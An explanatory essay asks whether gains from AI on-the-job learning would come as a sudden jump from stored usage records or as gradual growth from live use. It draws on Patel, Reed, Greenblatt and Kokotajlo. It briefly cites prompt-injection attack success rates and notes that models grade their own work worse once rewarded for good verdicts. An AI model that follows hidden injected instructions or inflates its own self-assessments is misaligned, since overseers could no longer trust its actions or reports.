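# Whether gains from AI on-the-job learning arrive as a stock or a flow

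## The claim of a sudden gain, and what stock and flow mean here

Continual learning is lasting improvement in an AI system that comes from its use after release. People learn this way. A new bookkeeper remembers the mistakes made in the first month and makes fewer in the sixth. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude do this only weakly, and many researchers think that is one of the main reasons AI can't do whole jobs.

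If somebody works out how AI systems can learn on the job, the gain might come at once, because AI companies hold records of their models' past work and a model could use the new method to learn from all of them. Or the gain might build up over weeks and months, if useful experience accumulates only after a system that can learn from it starts work.

### How models improve today

A language model is a network of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. Training adjusts the weights. An explainer from early 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, describes a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its weights. Developers first pretrain the model on enormous amounts of text, then post-train it into a useful assistant. They save the resulting weights as a checkpoint, a version they can release to users.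 Once the model is in service, its weights stay fixed, even when a user tells it that it did a good job.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, promises customers in *Model IDs and versioning* that it will not change the weights behind an existing model name and will release any updated version under a new name. Only the systems around the model, such as the safety filters and the software that routes requests, may change.

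Improvement therefore comes with the next release. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 has the date October 1, 2025 in its full name, and its successor, Haiku 5.5, came out in October 2026. Anthropic (2026) compared the two on a test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and web pages that a model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time against the old model and 7.1% against the new one. Haiku 4.5 itself learned nothing from a year of use, so a customer who still ran it in September 2026 had the same weights as one who signed up on the first day.

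The training data for these models may include feedback, bug reports and other user data that people have explicitly permitted Anthropic to train on. The use of one model can therefore affect its successor months later, but it does not improve the model already in service.

Companies have good reasons to freeze the weights. New training tends to overwrite what a network already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Developers can limit the forgetting by continuing from the existing weights and mixing in some older data. As a reader of the Transformer piece pointed out, this means Transformer overstates the problem when it writes that developers have to retrain a model on everything it learned before plus the new material. Malicious users could also easily corrupt a model that adjusted itself after every piece of feedback.

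Anything a model keeps between sessions is stored outside its weights. During a session it works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that a window of 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) holds about as much as a 300-page book. A model can pick up a new notation or writing style from a handful of examples in that window, but the window empties when the session ends. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients cannot form new memories and rely on diaries and notebooks. Developers have built similar aids for models: databases from which a program fetches relevant passages, profiles that summarize a user's earlier chats, and instruction files that a coding assistant reads at the start of each session.

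These notebooks have become more elaborate, though none of the changes involve the model's weights. ChatGPT at first saved a memory only on a strong cue, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that curates memories from past chats. Anthropic offers businesses something similar for agents, which are models that carry out tasks step by step with tools. Several agents can share one store of notes, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. In May 2026 Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced "dreaming", a scheduled job that reviews agents' past sessions for patterns a single agent would miss, such as recurring mistakes. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that a dream leaves the old notes untouched and writes a new set, with duplicates merged and stale entries replaced, so that the customer can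 inspect the result and discard it.

### What counts as continual learning

Such notes already count as continual learning, since something useful persists from the system's own work. Whether a system learns continually at all is nearly a yes-or-no question, but systems that do can vary in how well they do it. A good continual learner updates all the time, keeps its old abilities as it gains new ones, and learns a lot from each experience, which researchers call sample efficiency.

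The improvement can be stored in several places. Further training can put it in the model's weights. It can stay in the context window if the session never ends or a summary carries over into the next one. It can also go into a memory bank, an outside store of notes or compressed records that the system consults when they seem relevant. The program around the model, which controls when the model is called and what happens to its answers, can change too, for instance by adding a planning step after repeated failures. An agent may also write itself a script and keep it as a tool for next time.

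Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who often interviews AI researchers on his podcast, doubts that notes will ever be enough. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing detailed instructions for the next, who has to play from them without practice. However good the instructions become, he argues, no student will play Charlie Parker just by reading them. Patel had seen a milder version of this problem with the coding assistant Claude Code. It sometimes undid an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

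*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* grants that very large context windows with good retrieval may be enough for every practical purpose, just as airplanes fly without flapping their wings. The essay still leans toward updating the weights, because learning within the window probably recombines abstractions the model already has, while training can form new ones. The choice also affects timing, since a note takes effect as soon as another copy of the model reads it, whereas a change to the weights needs a training run.

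### Patel's discontinuity

The claim under dispute comes from Patel's June 2025 essay. He saw language models' fundamental problem as their failure to get better with practice as a person would, and he expected a "huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once someone solved it. By then he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at the work, which impressed him. He guessed that if all AI progress stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

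His reason is that a model works as a fleet, meaning all its copies at work at the same time. Patel expects those copies to "amalgamate their learnings", whereas a human employee's experience stays with one person. One system would then in effect be learning every job in the economy. It might quite rapidly become a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, without any further advance in algorithms.

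The argument depends on pooling, which means combining what separate copies or customers' systems have learned into one shared model. Fourteen months later, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* distinguished pooling from updating one customer's own weights. Patel thought pooling might be harder, though he expected researchers to manage it in time. Without pooling, each company's assistant would slowly learn that company's ways, but no single system would learn every job.

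Patel's claim is less definite than the word "discontinuity" suggests. It concerns the models' value, which can jump even when their ability improves only slightly. For example, a trainee who becomes slightly more reliable may go from not worth employing to worth employing within a week. The proposed mechanism is AIs learning while they do their jobs, which takes time, and Patel's argument does not mention a new learner catching up on old records. Nor did he expect a company to suddenly announce that it had solved the problem. He expected a "broken early version" to come first and give people plenty of notice, because labs rush to release whatever they have. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, later expected the progress to be gradual.

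*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* contains the same ambiguity. It describes a possible "step change in general capability as models suddenly accumulate skills", but skills usually accumulate gradually unless there is already a stock of them to acquire.

Some doubt that the gain would be so large. In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that AIs fell short on most useful tasks in 2025 because they were poor at acting on their own or got confused, rather than because they lacked on-the-job learning. To the extent that this remains true, better learning from experience would remove only one of several obstacles.

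### A learner, and something to learn from

Continual learning needs experience and a learner, which is the method that turns that experience into lasting improvement. An agent's experience comes mainly as trajectories. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of one task, including the model's inputs, its actions and their results.

AI models already get plenty of experience from serving users. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says this work takes between 30% and 50% of a lab's computing power, and complains that it does almost nothing to improve the model. In the subtitle, he accuses the labs of throwing away their most valuable data. If he means only that they have not learned from the data, the records may still be there for a later model that can learn from them, but if the labs deleted the data or never kept it, that model will have no past records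 to use.

Suppose a woman who cannot read has kept 2,000 letters in a drawer, and the mail brings two more a day. The letters in the drawer are a stock, an amount that exists at a given moment. The two a day are a flow, an amount per unit of time. If she learns to read, she can get through the drawer, nearly three years of mail, in a few weeks. After that, she has two new letters a day to read. If she had burned the old letters, the same skill would have given her only two a day to read from the start.

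In the AI case, the backlog is the stored records of past use that a new learner could be trained on, and the stock is the usable part of that backlog. Some records have become less useful with age, so one that is half as useful for training as a fresh record should count for half.

If the stock is *S* and the daily flow is *F*, then after *t* days of live use the learner has had *S* + *F* × *t* to learn from. Live use takes *S* / *F* days to match the backlog, which is 1,000 days for the letters. The backlog would hardly matter if this took only a few days for a real AI system, but if it took several years, most of what the learner could get in its first months would already be available on the first day.

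### Three capability curves

Suppose someone plots an AI system's capability against time and marks the day the first good learner is released. The line could take one of three shapes.

It could jump on that day and then stay flat. This would happen if the stock is large and the flow adds little, either because new work mostly repeats the old records or because the company trains on its backlog once and then freezes the weights again. To a customer, the jump would look like an unusually good new release.

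It could start to climb that day without a jump, as expected if the stock is close to zero. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, described such a course in another comment on Patel's essay. In the scenario, developers add a further round of training every week and eventually every day, using a growing share of data from real jobs, and they replace a clumsy early method with a better one within the year. Patel imagines something similar for the end of 2027. An AI works alongside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up, and the base model absorbs what that copy learned. In the next round, it can take on work slightly further from anything it was trained for. The climb could steepen over time, because each round makes harder work possible and harder work may provide better lessons.

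The last possibility is a jump followed by a climb, as the system learns first from the backlog and then from live use. The relative size of the two can vary widely. If returns diminish, so that the system learns less from the thousandth record of a routine task than from the tenth, it learns the easy lessons from a large backlog and then improves more slowly. If it can learn things from live use that no old record contains, the climb may eventually be much larger than the jump.

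The records alone do not determine the size of the jump. Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations of computation and expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. On those figures, a learner that matched the best humans in sample efficiency and used about as much computation as a brain would produce vastly superhuman AI almost immediately. He concluded that AIs must either learn less from each experience or need much more computation to learn as much. In the second case, limited processing capacity would spread learning from the backlog over time, so the gain would be gradual instead of sudden.

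The release date can also make a gradual gain look sudden. A company might spend two months training on its backlog before it releases anything. Its staff would see steady improvement over those months, while everyone else would see a jump on release day. How fast a gain must be to count as sudden is partly a matter of definition.

People get more warning if gains arrive gradually than if they arrive in a jump. With a gradual climb, employers and regulators can study weaker versions for weeks or months, but tests done before release go out of date. For this reason, Patel prefers monthly or quarterly inspections, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that later updates could overwrite a model's safety training. A jump gives the public almost no notice, although a company that learns from its backlog before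 release at least has a finished checkpoint to test.

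## The case that experience builds up only after release

On the flow view, a company that releases a good learner is like an employer who has just hired a gifted graduate. She may be the best person in the office by next spring, but on her first morning she doesn't know who the customers are. In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. On the day researchers finish a learner, the model knows exactly what it knew the day before.
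2. Getting good at a job takes practice, which means attempts at the job whose results the learner can see.
3. For most jobs, nobody has records of such attempts. Companies have text about the work, and perhaps records of AI systems doing the easier parts of it.
4. A better learner gets more out of each piece of experience, but it gets nothing out of experience that does not exist. Simulated practice cannot fill the gap, because nobody can simulate how real customers will react.
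5. The practice therefore has to come from real use after release.
6. Real use takes time. Customers have to sign up and hand over work, and the work has to run its course before anyone knows how well it went.
7. Capability therefore climbs over weeks or months, at roughly the pace at which useful experience comes in.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody yet has the records a model would learn from. If a company already holds plenty of usable records, the model can start learning from them as soon as the learning method is ready, and the rest of the argument no longer follows.

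### Work that leaves no record

Tom Reed (2026) gives the fullest defense of these steps in *The Goodhart Singularity*, though he was arguing about a different question. He disputes many people's expectation that once AI systems can do AI research, a datacenter full of automated researchers will soon produce a system that beats people at everything, with hardly any contact with the outside world. Reed thinks such a system would mostly get better at its own tests. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. His reasons apply just as well to a new learner that nobody has yet put to work.

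Reed starts from how models acquire skills now. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Mechanize, a company that builds them, says one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure noticed in a leading model. Reed takes this as a sign that models get good at what they practice and not at much else. Patel made a similar point in December 2025. Labs were paying a chain of suppliers for environments in which models practice using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, and he thought this would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job.

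That evidence is less relevant to this question than it seems, because it concerns how far skills carry over under today's training methods, while the dispute is about what happens after someone finds a better method.

Reed's argument about missing data does not have this weakness. He argues that for most tasks, the text that models train on contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps someone took to do the work. Coding is the main exception, because the code programmers put online is the work itself. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labor to make up for the missing data. He thinks most other work is in that position today. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning that startup founders do not publish their fundraising negotiations the way programmers publish code. Training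 a model on writing about a job is then like training AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games.

Reed therefore thinks that better sample efficiency won't help. A learner that gets an amount *e* from each of *n* records gets *e* × *n* in total, which is zero when *n* is zero, however large *e* is. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on whether *n* is really zero or only small. With a hundred records of some task, a learner that is a thousand times more efficient could do as much as today's methods do with a hundred thousand. Reed admits that his claim about the data is partly a guess. He feels sure that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort, but that example is unusual. It seems much more likely that some AI companies have useful records of bookkeeping or customer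 support.

### What only real customers can supply

A lab might try to make up for missing records by simulating the work. The simpler of Reed's two objections is that a lab can't tell whether a model is improving at a job unless it can check the results against the real thing. Even coding has this problem. On SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Most jobs are harder to grade than coding. The only test of restaurant management that Reed would trust is opening a restaurant.

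Reed's other objection, which he calls more speculative, comes from economics. He borrows it from Friedrich Hayek and notes that Ludwig von Mises had made the point earlier. What millions of people want shows up only in how they respond to actual offers. Customers' reactions to a new product don't exist until it is on sale, so an AI lab can't collect them beforehand. Reed compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the plan is useless about five minutes into the game.

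This is the best argument for the flow view, because it would hold even if AI companies had saved every record perfectly. But it doesn't cover all work, since a tax return is correct or incorrect however the market responds to it. Where the argument does apply, it probably proves less than Reed wants, because experience with a market loses some of its value as the market changes, but rarely all of it. A salesperson with ten years' experience meets new customers every week, and the ten years still help because this year's customers have a lot in common with last year's.

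Reed allows some exceptions. Anthropic uses its own models for coding, so it gets real feedback internally, and he thinks the same is true of some marketing, communications and legal work. A lab could also recreate parts of the economy, for instance by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he expects that to be slow and very expensive.

A larger gap separates Reed's argument from the flow view. If he is right, experience has to come from real use, but AI companies have had real users for years. A frozen model that drafts a sales email today gets a reply from a real customer, even though the model learns nothing from the reply. Someone who holds the flow view therefore also has to argue that the records of this use are missing or poor, or that the frozen models never attempted the work that matters.

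Records have serious gaps, partly because AI systems have never attempted some kinds of work. Customers give an AI system the jobs it can already do. Suppose a firm lets an agent sort its invoices but negotiates with suppliers itself. After a year it has thousands of records of sorted invoices and none of an AI negotiating. It will let an agent try a negotiation only once the agent is good enough to trust with one, so that experience can't exist before such an agent does. Herbie Bradley, whom Reed credits with much of this line of thought, adds that the work may change as AI systems take over parts of it, in which case there would be no old records of the new work.

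A lot of useful knowledge also comes from experience of one particular workplace, which a system that has never worked there lacks. Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, that a job involves a hundred such chores a day, and that nobody will build a training program for each one.

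But the same essay gives a reason to expect a fast start. Patel imagines an AI worker that joins a firm, reads all its messages and files within minutes, and immediately picks up the skills of the AI workers already there. Those files and skills would be a small stock, held by the customer instead of the AI company. A firm with good files might therefore skip much of the slow period that the flow view predicts.

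### Release as the start of training

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that he expected deployment itself to include a period of learning by trial and error. Sutskever thinks the term "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, has misled people into expecting a finished mind that can do every job. By that standard, he said, a human is not an AGI either, since people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning to get it. He hopes to build something more like a "superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which would know little at first and then learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He agreed when Patel asked whether the system would join an organization the way a human worker does.

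If the comparison with new employees holds, it gives a rough idea of the timing. Patel guessed that new employees at Sutskever's company become net productive after about six months. In an earlier forecast for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he imagined an AI video editor that after six months would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. An AI system might need much less time, because many copies can learn at once, or more, because it learns less from each experience. Sutskever would not say how fast the economic effects would come. He thought very rapid growth was possible, but said that the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds.

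Sutskever's picture fits his own company, Safe Superintelligence, better than it fits its rivals. When he gave the interview, the company was concentrating on research and had no product to sell. Without users it had no records of use, so its stock was zero and everything its learner gained from use would have to come after release. OpenAI and Anthropic have served enormous numbers of people. A new learner from either company could in principle start by reading records of earlier models' work, a possibility Sutskever did not discuss.

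By August 2026, Patel was applying the flow view to competition between labs. He imagined a base model that changes every day in response to millions of sessions of work. Anthropic had used its model Mythos internally since February and released it to the public only in June. Today a lab loses some sales from such a delay. If models learned mainly from use, Patel argues, it would also lose four months of learning. A rival whose model was worse at release could get ahead by releasing it sooner, so labs would feel pressure to release their smartest models early.

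Delaying release matters less for a lab that already has a large stock of usable records. Suppose two labs have models that learn equally well and gain the same experience from each day of live use, but one lab releases its model 120 days before the other. If neither has any usable records, the early lab has 120 days' worth of experience when the late one releases, and the late one has none. If both start with records worth two years of live use, the early lab has 850 days' worth and the late one 730, a lead of about 16%. Patel's warning is therefore strongest if the stock is small.

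A model held back from release could still learn from use inside the company. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos during those four months, and a version that could learn would have learned from them. They would have given it a lot of programming and AI research but very little work in fields such as hospital administration. The delay would therefore hold back learning most in the kinds of work that AI companies do not do themselves.

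Patel also expects customers to find it hard to switch providers. Once a system has learned a firm's ways, replacing it would be like firing an employee with months of knowledge of the organization and training a new one from scratch. He predicts that labs will offer discounts to businesses that let models train on their sessions, and may withhold the best models from those that refuse. His prediction about switching assumes that the months of learning are hard to repeat. If a firm could keep its old records and a competitor's model could catch up from them over a weekend, the firm could switch fairly easily.

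### A weak learner would also make the gain gradual

The argument so far assumes that the AI learns well, and concerns what it would have to learn from. Another reason to expect a gradual gain is that the first AIs to learn on the job will probably be bad at it.

Patel made this case in December 2025 by comparing continual learning with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context window. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be very powerful, but it did not solve it, and models were still getting better at it five years later. Patel expected some lab to release something in 2026 that it would call continual learning and that would be real progress, but he thought learning as well as a human does might take another 5 to 10 years. He did not expect the first lab to pull far ahead, because other labs would see roughly how its version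 worked, copy it and improve it a little. He also expected the model to learn less from each additional copy at work than from the one before.

Early research prototypes fit this picture. In November 2025 Google published a method called Nested Learning, in which some of a model's weights change quickly to take in new information while others change slowly to preserve what it learned earlier. A model built this way, HOPE, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. But Transformer reported that it had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Google's leading model at the time, and that Google had not tested whether it could learn new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the method was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less". Sholto Douglas of Anthropic was more hopeful, predicting that researchers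 would solve the problem in a satisfying way during 2026, though in August of that year Patel was still writing about continual learning as something to come.

Daniel Kokotajlo also expects the learner to improve in stages, but much faster. In a comment on Patel's December essay, he stood by the progression in *AI 2027*, where increasingly frequent training runs give way to a better method, though he thought it would take longer than in the scenario. The better method comes once AI is doing much of the research. He suggested that if the problem needed another 5 to 15 years of research at the ordinary pace, automated researchers might solve it in one to three.

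The *AI 2027* scenario shows that learning can be gradual without any customers. In its January 2027 entry, a fictional company called OpenBrain has decided not to release its model Agent-2 to the public, but still updates the model's weights every day using data that the previous day's version produced. Agent-2 practices on video games, coding challenges and research tasks, and it also learns from recordings of people whom OpenBrain pays to do long tasks. By March, three huge datacenters produce training data and two more update the weights, and Agent-2 gets smarter every day.

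Reed was arguing against scenarios such as *AI 2027*. He would expect its Agent-2 model to become excellent at coding and at OpenBrain's own tests but remain poor at most other jobs. He and Kokotajlo both expect gradual gains instead of a sudden jump, but for nearly opposite reasons. Reed thinks the experience is missing. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can make or buy most of the experience it needs but lacks a good enough method for learning from it.

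Kokotajlo does give live use an important role elsewhere in the same comment. He imagines a large group of AI agents that study their own trajectories, talk to customers, work out which skills they lack, then build practice environments for those skills and train on them. Such a group might need a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a job and still learn it sooner, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting data. He thinks this would fail for a skill like winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. For such skills, the number of chances to practice limits the pace of learning, however good the method is.

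AI safety researchers disagree about how soon any of this will happen. Nine of them allowed the organizers of an informal 2026 survey to publish their answers. Seven of the nine gave a forecast, and five of those put the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years below 50%. One of the five said 40%, but would have said 65% for working prototypes kept from wide use by cost, reliability or security, which is close to Patel's idea of a weak first version. Another respondent suggested that further gains in capability may require broad deployment, as Reed argues. Nine people are too few to show how common these opinions are in the field, and none of the forecasts addressed whether the gain would come from old records or new ones.

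A weak first learner would make progress gradual even with an enormous backlog of records. Suppose a company has records worth 1,000 days of live use, and its first learner picks up only 1% of the lessons in them. On release day the model gains 10 days' worth of lessons, which few customers would notice. Six months later a better version picks up 5% of everything collected by then, or 59 days' worth, and after a year a third version picks up 20%, or 273 days' worth. In this invented example, the gain grows 27-fold in a year while the records grow by just over a third. Most of the experience would have been there from the start, but an outside observer who saw the steady climb might conclude that it had built up after release.

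If capability climbs gradually because experience is scarce, it should rise fastest at the companies with the most users, and a model that nobody uses should not improve. If it climbs gradually because the learning method is weak, the model should improve whenever researchers improve the method, even in a month with few new users. A weak method also leaves most of the backlog of experience unused, so a much better one in the third year could produce the jump that did not happen at release.

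## The case that stored experience could be learned from at once

On the stock view, capability could jump as soon as somebody finds a good enough learning method, because the experience already exists. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model around the clock. In one day they work 240,000 hours, equal to 120 years of work for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. Yet the copies are no better the next day, because nobody has updated their weights. If models learned consistently from what their copies already experience, they might become radically better at real work.

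The idea has been around for a while. *We Need To Know About Continual Learning*, an online forum post, suggested that ChatGPT's conversation histories held millions of interactions a model could learn from. Its author wondered whether people would eventually want to discourage companies from training models larger than GPT-4 on their own raw chat logs.

Supporters of the flow view can fairly reply that most of those hours went into work the models could already do. But hard jobs involve many of the same tasks as easy ones. A firm that never lets its agent negotiate with suppliers may still have records of the agent reading contracts, checking old invoices and writing to suppliers about late deliveries. A good learner might get much of what a negotiator needs from such records, though probably not a sense of when to walk away from a deal.

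### Experience without a method

Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that programmers run from a text terminal, gives a small example of a backlog of unused experience. Microsoft (2026) reports on a developer blog that the program saved every session to a database on the user's computer, but the agent could not read it. Programmers spent five to ten minutes at a time repeating information the agent had been given shortly before. The post presents its author's tool for looking up those sessions. The tool can list the ten files a user touched yesterday for about 50 tokens, compared with about 2,000 to explain the same background again. Looking up a file name is much easier than learning a skill, but the old sessions became useful as soon as the agent could read them, as the stock view predicts.

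Learning a skill from old sessions is harder. Someone has to work out which of the hundreds of steps in a record made the difference, then train that lesson into the weights without damaging the model's other abilities. Training indiscriminately can make a model worse as easily as better.

Models learn efficiently within a session. Patel compares this with training, using the open model Llama 3 70B. The model builds up 320 kilobytes of internal representation for each token in its context window, but in training it has room for only about 0.075 bits per token, some 35 million times less. So the problem is to move what a model learns during a session into its weights, in a far more compact form.

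Patel's leading candidate for this is on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model to imitate a better-informed copy of itself. The teacher has a long session in its context window, and the student is the same model without that session. The student attempts a real problem, and training pushes its prediction of each token toward the teacher's. Nobody has to score the result, so the method could work for jobs where success is hard to measure, but the teacher must have learned the right things during the session.

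Patel describes doing this at the end of a week's work, while the session is still open. But the teacher mainly needs the text of the session, so a company that had saved the text could in principle load a session from last year and train on it. Experiments would have to test whether a model learns as much from old records as from fresh ones.

### Greenblatt's calculation

Ryan Greenblatt's reply to Patel's June 2025 essay suggests how large the jump could be. Patel had doubted that reinforcement learning could ever resemble the way people learn at work, but Greenblatt thought it could. His best guess is that people mostly learn on the job by seeing for themselves, or hearing from a colleague, that something went well or badly, and then adjusting. Reinforcement learning also adjusts a model according to how well an attempt went, so he thinks the difference is one of degree. AIs learn less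 from each attempt, and they are worse at judging their own work, especially once training rewards them for a good verdict.

Both weaknesses matter for old records. Many saved sessions end without anyone telling the model how it did. A model that could reliably judge its own work might grade those sessions itself, even long after they ended.

If AIs caught up with people at learning, a training run of 10²⁷ operations could give a model the learning of about 3,300 people, because on Greenblatt's figures the run involves that many human lifetimes' worth of computation. A single model would know everything those people had each learned separately, and it could run in many copies. Even a run of 10²⁶ operations would cover more than 300 lifetimes. Greenblatt therefore expects such a learner to produce vastly superhuman AI almost immediately.

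If his caveat about computation holds, these numbers could be much smaller, because a learner might need to go over each experience many times to match a person. If it needs 100 times as much computation per experience as a brain does, the same training run covers 33 lifetimes, which would still be extraordinary. If it needs 3,300 times as much, the run covers one lifetime, and the company would have to choose which records to learn from first.

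The calculation also leaves out where the experience would come from. Learning from 3,300 lifetimes of experience requires a comparable amount of material, and enough text exists. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even 10 trillion tokens would be enough for 50,000 childhoods. But most of that text comes from books and websites, and a model trained on it has already seen it once. Reed argues that it contains plenty of commentary on jobs but few records of anyone doing them.

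A learner as good as Greenblatt imagines would therefore improve in two ways at once. It could get more out of the old training text, which would help even a company like Safe Superintelligence that had no users and no backlog of records from AI systems at work. It could also learn from such a backlog, and only that gain is continual learning. Greenblatt's "almost immediately" refers to both gains, so only part of the jump would come from the backlog.

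Greenblatt does not expect this to happen. He thinks AIs will probably make up for poor sample efficiency with many practice environments, heavy computation where feedback is scarce, and far more data than any person gets. He also expects AI to fully automate AI research before it matches the best humans at learning on the job. The calculation is more useful as a limiting case, showing that computing power would not be the bottleneck if a learner ever matched people on both counts.

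### Better learners can read the same records again

Training a model on stored records does not use them up, so when researchers find a better learning method, the next model can train on all of them again and learn what the last one missed.

Suppose again that a company has 1,000 days' worth of records from live use, and its current learner has picked up 5% of the lessons in them. If the company retrains on the same records with a new method that picks up 20%, it gains another 150 days' worth of lessons without any new customer use. With the new method, each further day of live use adds only 0.2 days' worth, so gaining as much from new use would take 750 days. Capability would then jump each time the method improved and climb slowly in between.

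*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organization Forethought, makes a similar point about AI research in general. It argues that AI systems that do AI research could improve very rapidly without much new data, partly because researchers can use the same data in every experiment. Progress in software largely means getting the same ability from less data and less computation.

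The essay also gives a reason to expect the jump to reach many kinds of work. A trained network usually does badly outside the area it trained for, so one trained on chess will play Go badly. Learning methods carry over much better: AlphaZero's method produced networks that mastered both games, and the Transformer, which was designed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. A lab could therefore develop its learner on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and then apply it to a backlog of bookkeeping or legal work. If the method learns as efficiently as a person, it would need no more examples than a person does, and they could be just as messy.

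This partly answers Reed's complaint about missing data, since a few hundred records of a job might be enough where today's methods need millions. But Forethought expects AI companies to lack even that much data on most real-world jobs at first, and to spend months collecting it. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, a model would have about 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of an intelligence explosion. Even a superb learner could therefore arrive before much of the data it needs, so the gains would come quickly but not all on the first day.

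A learner might also get more practice out of a record than the record contains. Patel's example is EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games. After two hours with a new game, it would probably beat a human novice who had played for as long. For each step in the real game, it played dozens of simulated games. Patel imagines language models similarly using what they had seen at work to build a simulation of a customer's business and practice in it. He calls this "dreaming", though unlike Anthropic's feature of the same name, it would change the model's weights. If it worked on saved sessions, a thousand records could supply far more than a thousand practice attempts. Patel considers the idea speculative because a business is much harder to simulate than a video game.

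### Notes that a new model can inherit

The stock view does not depend on updating weights, because a model can end each task by writing down what it learned. It keeps a few short notes that it always sees, such as "this customer wants replies in German", and puts longer documentation in searchable files. When the developer releases a new model, the customer gives it the notes and files, and it starts where the old one stopped.

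The notes that stay in the context window take up little room. Suppose the window holds a million tokens, and the model leaves half of it free for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, it fills the other half in 50 days. If it can condense each day's notes to 1,000 tokens, the space lasts 500 days, and by then a newer model will probably have replaced it. The newer model may also get more use out of the old notes, because it can drop those its training already covers, merge duplicates, and move rarely needed details into the files.

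A customer would see this as a jump on the day of the upgrade, even though the notes had built up slowly. But the notes would only make the new model better informed about one workplace. Any improvement in its general ability would still come from ordinary training before its release.

A model that has no predecessor at a firm can start with the firm's files. According to Patel, people who think long context windows will be enough ask why a model couldn't read the six months of experience a new employee needs to become productive. *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes people take in about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, six months of full-time work comes to roughly 2 million words, and a window of a million tokens would hold more than a third. The rest could stay in searchable files. On this estimate, a model could read in a day what a new employee hears and reads in half a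 year. But some of what people learn in those months never becomes text, such as how one laboratory's slides look under the microscope.

Companies already let users transfer what one AI assistant has stored about them to another. Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, invited people who used other AI apps to bring their memories, preferences and chat history to Google's Gemini. According to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories*, the user pastes a prompt into the old assistant, which writes a summary for the user to give to Gemini. Users can also upload chat archives of up to 5 gigabytes. Anthropic had already introduced a similar tool, promising that imported memory "makes your first conversation feel like your hundredth" (ITdaily, *Anthropic launches import tool to switch between AI platforms*). This is a modest version of the stock view, since the new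 assistant would benefit immediately from conversations it never had.

### What memory features did with old conversations

ChatGPT's memory upgrade of April 2025 is a good precedent because it could use old records from the day it came out. OpenAI announced in an April 10 note added to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that ChatGPT now referred to all of a user's past conversations, so people on its paid plans did not have to build up a new history first.

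The programmer Simon Willison noticed the effect soon after the launch, when he gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a large sign he had not asked for, for Half Moon Bay, the California town where he lives. When he asked about it, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned being there before.

Willison later got ChatGPT to print the summary it kept of him (*I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, 2025). The summary covered conversations from June 2024 to April 2025, most of them from before the feature existed. It dated his mentions of Half Moon Bay to June through October 2024, about six months or more before the launch. ChatGPT placed this summary in the context window at the start of each new chat. OpenAI had not trained the model on his chats to make this work.

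The sudden recall was sometimes unwelcome. Willison was testing whether a model could work out where a photo was taken, and had to start again when he realized it knew his town from earlier chats. A backlog can bring in unwanted information as quickly as useful facts.

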